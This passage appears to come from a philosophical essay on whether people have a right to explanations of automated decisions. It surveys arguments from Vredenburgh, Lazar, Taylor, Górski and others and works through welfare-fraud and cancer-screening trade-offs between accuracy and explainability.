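Explanations and appeals correct so few wrongful decisions that an organisation might do more good by spending the money on a more accurate system. Most philosophers who defend a right to explanation wouldn't accept this as a substitute, because they think explanations have purposes besides catching mistakes. If a welfare office's software never got a claim wrong, a woman it refused would have no error to find, but she might still want to know what would make her eligible, whether the rule is fair and who chose it. Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, point out that researchers have paid much more attention to making AI explainable than to why anyone should have a right to an explanation.

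### Knowing the rules

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and fired some of them based on its results. The teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) compares people in this position to Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* who is never told what he is accused of. He cannot adjust his behaviour to rules he doesn't know, show that he kept them, or have any say in what they are.

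Vredenburgh calls what Josef K. lacks "informed self-advocacy", the ability to plan around an institution's rules, hold officials to account when they misapply them, and argue for different ones. On this account, such an interest supports a right to explanation only if it is important, widespread and under threat, if explanations protect it better than the alternatives do, and if nobody could reasonably reject the burdens the right would impose. The interest is strong enough when an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it, as a court or a welfare office does.

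Vredenburgh asks for fairly modest explanations. To plan, a borrower needs to know the lender's rule and what generally helps people satisfy it. To object, she needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it. Neither usually requires knowing how the model processed her own file.

Vredenburgh thinks evidence of unfairness isn't enough. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father used this to file a discrimination complaint. His father was a retired lawyer, and most people don't have a lawyer in the family. Someone rejected over her credit score probably won't know that employers treat it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor one.

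The main difficulty is that a general explanation may not help the person who gets it, and writing one for each person is expensive. Vredenburgh's solution is to combine general explanations with experts whom people can consult for free, like the caseworkers who once helped welfare applicants in Indiana. After the state began automating the process, people received notices that read "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which document or signature was missing. For high-stakes decisions that impose a harm or withhold an entitlement, Vredenburgh would rule out any system so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with its rules.

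Vredenburgh uses the Australian welfare debts as one example. Once campaigners publicised the averaging method, people could dispute their bills without learning anything more about how the software had handled their own case. But the government kept averaging incomes until late 2019, so knowing the rule did much more to help individuals defend themselves than to change the rule.

Informed self-advocacy gives the woman refused by the infallible welfare office a claim to know the rule, even though the refusal was correct. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) argues similarly that when opaque systems make life-changing decisions, they make it harder for people to shape their own lives. But both arguments give the office little reason to send an explanation if she can't understand it, or if she can neither change anything it mentions nor object to it.

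### Who has the right to decide?

A different argument would apply even if nobody ever used an explanation to plan or appeal. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power, the ability to shape other people's lives when they can't shape yours. He argues that power is justified only if it is used for good ends, through proper procedures, and by someone with the right to hold it, so even the subjects of a wise and kind dictator have good reason to overthrow him.

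To illustrate the connection with explanation, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. Lazar argues that she has no authority over you because she can't prove her appointment, even though the town meant to give her that authority. In general, people must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.

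Decisions must be explained even when they lead to good results. Lazar compares a community that relies on decisions it can't understand to someone who follows her horoscope in everything and happens to do well. She is less in control of her life than someone who makes the same choices and knows why.

This duty is mainly owed to the political community, and only partly to the person a decision is about. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn:

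- what rules a system applies and what data it uses
- whether it treats similar people alike
- whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a result
- who made the choices behind it, and who authorised them to

None of this requires a detailed account of the inside of a neural network. Elected representatives could receive the more sensitive parts in confidence, so the government wouldn't have to tell fraudsters how to avoid detection.

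Lazar's argument strongly supports public documentation and audits, but only weakly supports individual letters. A government could fully meet the publicity requirement without ever telling the woman why she was refused. The argument also applies only to power that governs people. A small lender hardly governs an applicant it turns down, although a credit bureau whose scores every bank uses comes closer.

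Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe the individual proper consideration, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates this duty. Part of the duty concerns evidence, and here they discuss accuracy, ignoring available evidence and using morally inadmissible evidence. Another part concerns the rule for acting on the evidence.

Suppose a bank's software refuses an applicant because of her ethnic background, when her income alone would have led to the same result. She loses no money, but the bank has still wronged her by considering her application in the wrong way. If the software is opaque, the bank may not know it has done so. This is a good reason for the bank to understand its own decisions. It is less clear that the bank must also explain them to her, except to show that it has considered her properly.

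### Do institutions really owe people reasons?

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would be valuable but doubts that people have a right to them. To judge whether a decision was fair, a person often has to know both which factor counted and why. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The refusal may be fair if such a history shows that people handle credit responsibly, but much less fair if it mainly shows that they are rich.

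With a complex model, it may be impossible to identify even the factor behind a decision. Software has no reasons of its own, and Taylor compares asking it to account for its actions to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. Taking a right to explanation seriously would also require far more openness from banks, hospitals and police forces than anyone ever demanded of bank managers and actuaries.

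Taylor would therefore judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a lender's software consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to act without first working out why.

The bank that chose the software does have reasons, though. Its staff decided to use loan history and can say what evidence led them to do so. Taylor acknowledges that a system's decisions may reflect the reasons of the company using it, but notes that companies often keep those reasons secret too. That secrecy is a weak objection to a right to explanation, since ending it would be a main purpose of the right. Taylor's point is stronger for patterns a model has found by itself, where the only honest reason for using them may be that they improved the model's predictions.

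Judging by outcomes also overlooks whether people know how to respond to a decision. A bank could publish figures showing that it makes few mistakes and treats different groups fairly, and a refused applicant would still have no idea what to do next. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect people's autonomy.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases there is no such right. They consider several versions of it, including a right to an explanation of a specific decision and one to a higher-level explanation of the whole system. They find each version superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

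Much of the evidence on appeals supports those who doubt that everyone is owed an explanation. The loan applicant whose file contained a namesake's debts, for example, needed to see the file more than she needed an explanation. But even rare cases can justify giving everyone an explanation if nobody can tell in advance who will need it. Suppose a welfare office refuses 100,000 people a year, each explanation costs €2, and one in every thousand refusals is wrongful in a way that only an explanation would expose. The office would spend €200,000 to help 100 people, or €2,000 each, which is cheap if they would otherwise lose their homes. If an explanation would expose only one wrongful refusal in 100,000, the office should spend the money on checking its data instead.

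### Do we expect more of machines than of people?

People often can't explain their own decisions either. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suggest that we may hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because we overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer who says that an applicant "seemed unreliable" may not know what influenced her, and may have come up with that reason afterwards. Karlan and Kugelberg similarly object to demanding more justification for some automated decisions than for comparable policies.

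Lazar replies that an institution can explain a decision without reading an official's mind. It can say what procedure the official followed, what evidence she used, whether she treated similar cases alike and whether she had the authority to decide. An organisation that uses software can answer the same questions, so Lazar isn't asking more of machines than of people. Vredenburgh's argument also applies to human bureaucracies, such as the one that prosecutes Josef K. Under British government guidance, employers are already expected to have clear disciplinary rules and to record their reasons for any action they take.

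There is still a good reason to check software more strictly than people. If one of a bank's 50 loan officers is prejudiced against people from a certain district, she will handle about 2 per cent of their applications. If the bank replaces all 50 with a program that has learned the same prejudice, it will handle all of them. Lazar similarly points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. This difference in scale is an argument for more thorough audits, though not necessarily for longer explanations to applicants.

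Grote and Paulo (2025) doubt that most people could use such letters. According to Huang and Grote, they argue that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which lay people can't be expected to have. Counterfactual explanations are easier to understand, since children learn sometime between the ages of five and twelve to reason about what might have happened. But an applicant who understands one may still not know whether the refusal was a mistake.

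Vredenburgh's free experts would help with this, but people could come to depend on them. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that both counterfactuals and transparency can make people dependent on others despite promising to empower them, and proposes explanations that help the public scrutinise those in power. A caseworker paid by the welfare office may hesitate to help a claimant win against it, so an adviser from an independent legal aid service would be better.

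### Explanation or justification?

If technical explanations are of little use to ordinary people, perhaps the law should require something else. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski argues that someone refused credit needs a justification. The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how a person arrives at a conclusion and how she defends it. A judge has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, but nobody expects her to report which neurons fired while she was deciding the case.

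Górski thinks technical methods often explain a decision the way a description of neurons would, by giving the mechanism instead of the reasons. An applicant who reads that her age contributed 40 per cent to her rejection has learned something about the model, but not why the bank considers her age a good reason to reject her. Górski also compares a credit score to expert testimony. A Polish judge who relies on an expert can't justify a ruling by simply saying that the expert has decided, and a bank shouldn't be able to justify a rejection by simply citing a credit bureau's score.

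Despite the title, Górski wants the right to explanation to cover technical explanations as well as justifications. A justification would set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. Górski cites European data protection guidance that calls for some of the same things, including the categories of data an organisation used, why it considers them relevant and how it used the resulting profile in the decision.

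A justification would be much more useful to the applicant with the namesake's debts than a Shapley value of −45. The bank would have to state the fact it relied on, a debt share of 40 per cent, and she could see that it was wrong.

But the comparison between a bank and a judge has a flaw. A higher court can overturn a judge's ruling if her reasons are bad, so her reasons matter even if they aren't what first persuaded her. What a bank writes in a letter doesn't affect its software. Suppose the software refuses an applicant mainly because of her address, and an employee then writes that her debts are too high under the bank's lending policy. Her debts may be above the limit, and the limit may be sensible, but the bank doesn't follow it, because it lends to people with the same debts who live in richer districts.

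To discover this, someone would have to examine the model or compare her with other applicants. So although a justification differs from a technical explanation, it is of little use unless the bank can show that it really applies the reasons it gives. Lazar also thinks a justification alone is not enough, because a decision can be permissible in itself even though the organisation reached it improperly or had no authority to make it. Górski's proposal to require both is therefore more convincing than the paper's title.

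### A diagnosis and a fraud investigation

An organisation may have to choose between a more accurate system that nobody can explain and a less accurate one whose decisions can be explained. Readable models are often accurate enough to avoid this choice, but suppose that here they are not.

A hospital screens 10,000 people, 500 of whom have cancer. An opaque system finds 475 of the cancers. A system that explains its results finds 455, with the same number of false alarms, so choosing it would mean missing 20 more cancers. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that tested accuracy can matter more than explainability in medicine, since doctors already make many well-supported recommendations that they can't fully explain. For example, they used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

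Lazar largely accepts this for medicine. Clinical trials can measure how well the system works, patients in a good health service have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the right diagnosis. Vredenburgh's argument also seems to give patients little reason to object, because they don't have to follow a hospital's rules to be diagnosed correctly. And if the hospital owes patients proper consideration of the evidence, it should be reluctant to give up a test that finds more cancers. A patient still needs to know her diagnosis, how reliable it is and what treatments are available, but her doctor can tell her this without understanding the network.

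The trial has to measure what happens when doctors act on the results. The pneumonia model's mistake about asthma showed that accuracy on past records is not enough.

Suppose a welfare office handles 100,000 claims, 1,000 of them fraudulent. An opaque system flags 800 of the fraudulent claims and 2,000 honest ones. A system that gives reasons flags 700 fraudulent claims and 2,500 honest ones. The opaque system is better on both counts, but the office would have trouble establishing these figures. If it investigates only the claims that its software flags, it will never learn how many frauds it has missed, so it would also have to investigate a random sample of the others. The office also saves money by stopping a claimant's payments, so their interests differ, and she can't apply to a different office.

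The harm also depends on what happens to people after the software flags them. Suppose the office stops their payments until they clear their names. If only 10 per cent of the flagged honest claimants can do this quickly without being given a reason, the opaque system leaves 1,800 of them without money. If half can do it when they know the reason, the less accurate system that gives reasons leaves only 1,250 without money, so it does less harm to honest people.

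The moral disagreement is clearest if reasons help less than that. Suppose only 20 per cent of honest claimants can clear their names even when given a reason. The system that gives reasons then leaves 2,000 honest people without money, 200 more than the opaque one, and also catches less fraud. Taylor, Karlan and Kugelberg would presumably prefer the opaque system. Vredenburgh would probably rule it out, because it denies an entitlement to people who cannot learn what rule they supposedly broke. Lazar accepts that a valuable enough goal can outweigh the demand for legitimacy, but thinks something objectionable remains even then.

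The office can avoid most of this dilemma by using the opaque system only to choose which claims its staff will examine. It would stop a payment only when an investigator had found evidence to show the claimant, such as an undeclared salary. The claimant would then learn the whole case against her, even though nobody could tell her why the software had selected her claim.

This is probably the best arrangement, provided the office also checks whom the software selects. Górski mentions the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families and officials relied on the results because the "computer said so". If software sends investigators mostly to one group, most of the fraud they find will be there, and honest people in that group will face far more questioning than honest people elsewhere. The evidence in each case could be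 sound, so the office would notice the disparity only by comparing the groups.

The hospital would face similar objections if it used its software to decide which patients get a scarce treatment. It might want to save money or treat as many people as possible, while each patient wants the treatment for herself. A patient who didn't get it would have good reason to ask what rule the hospital used and who approved it, even if the software's predictions were the most accurate available.
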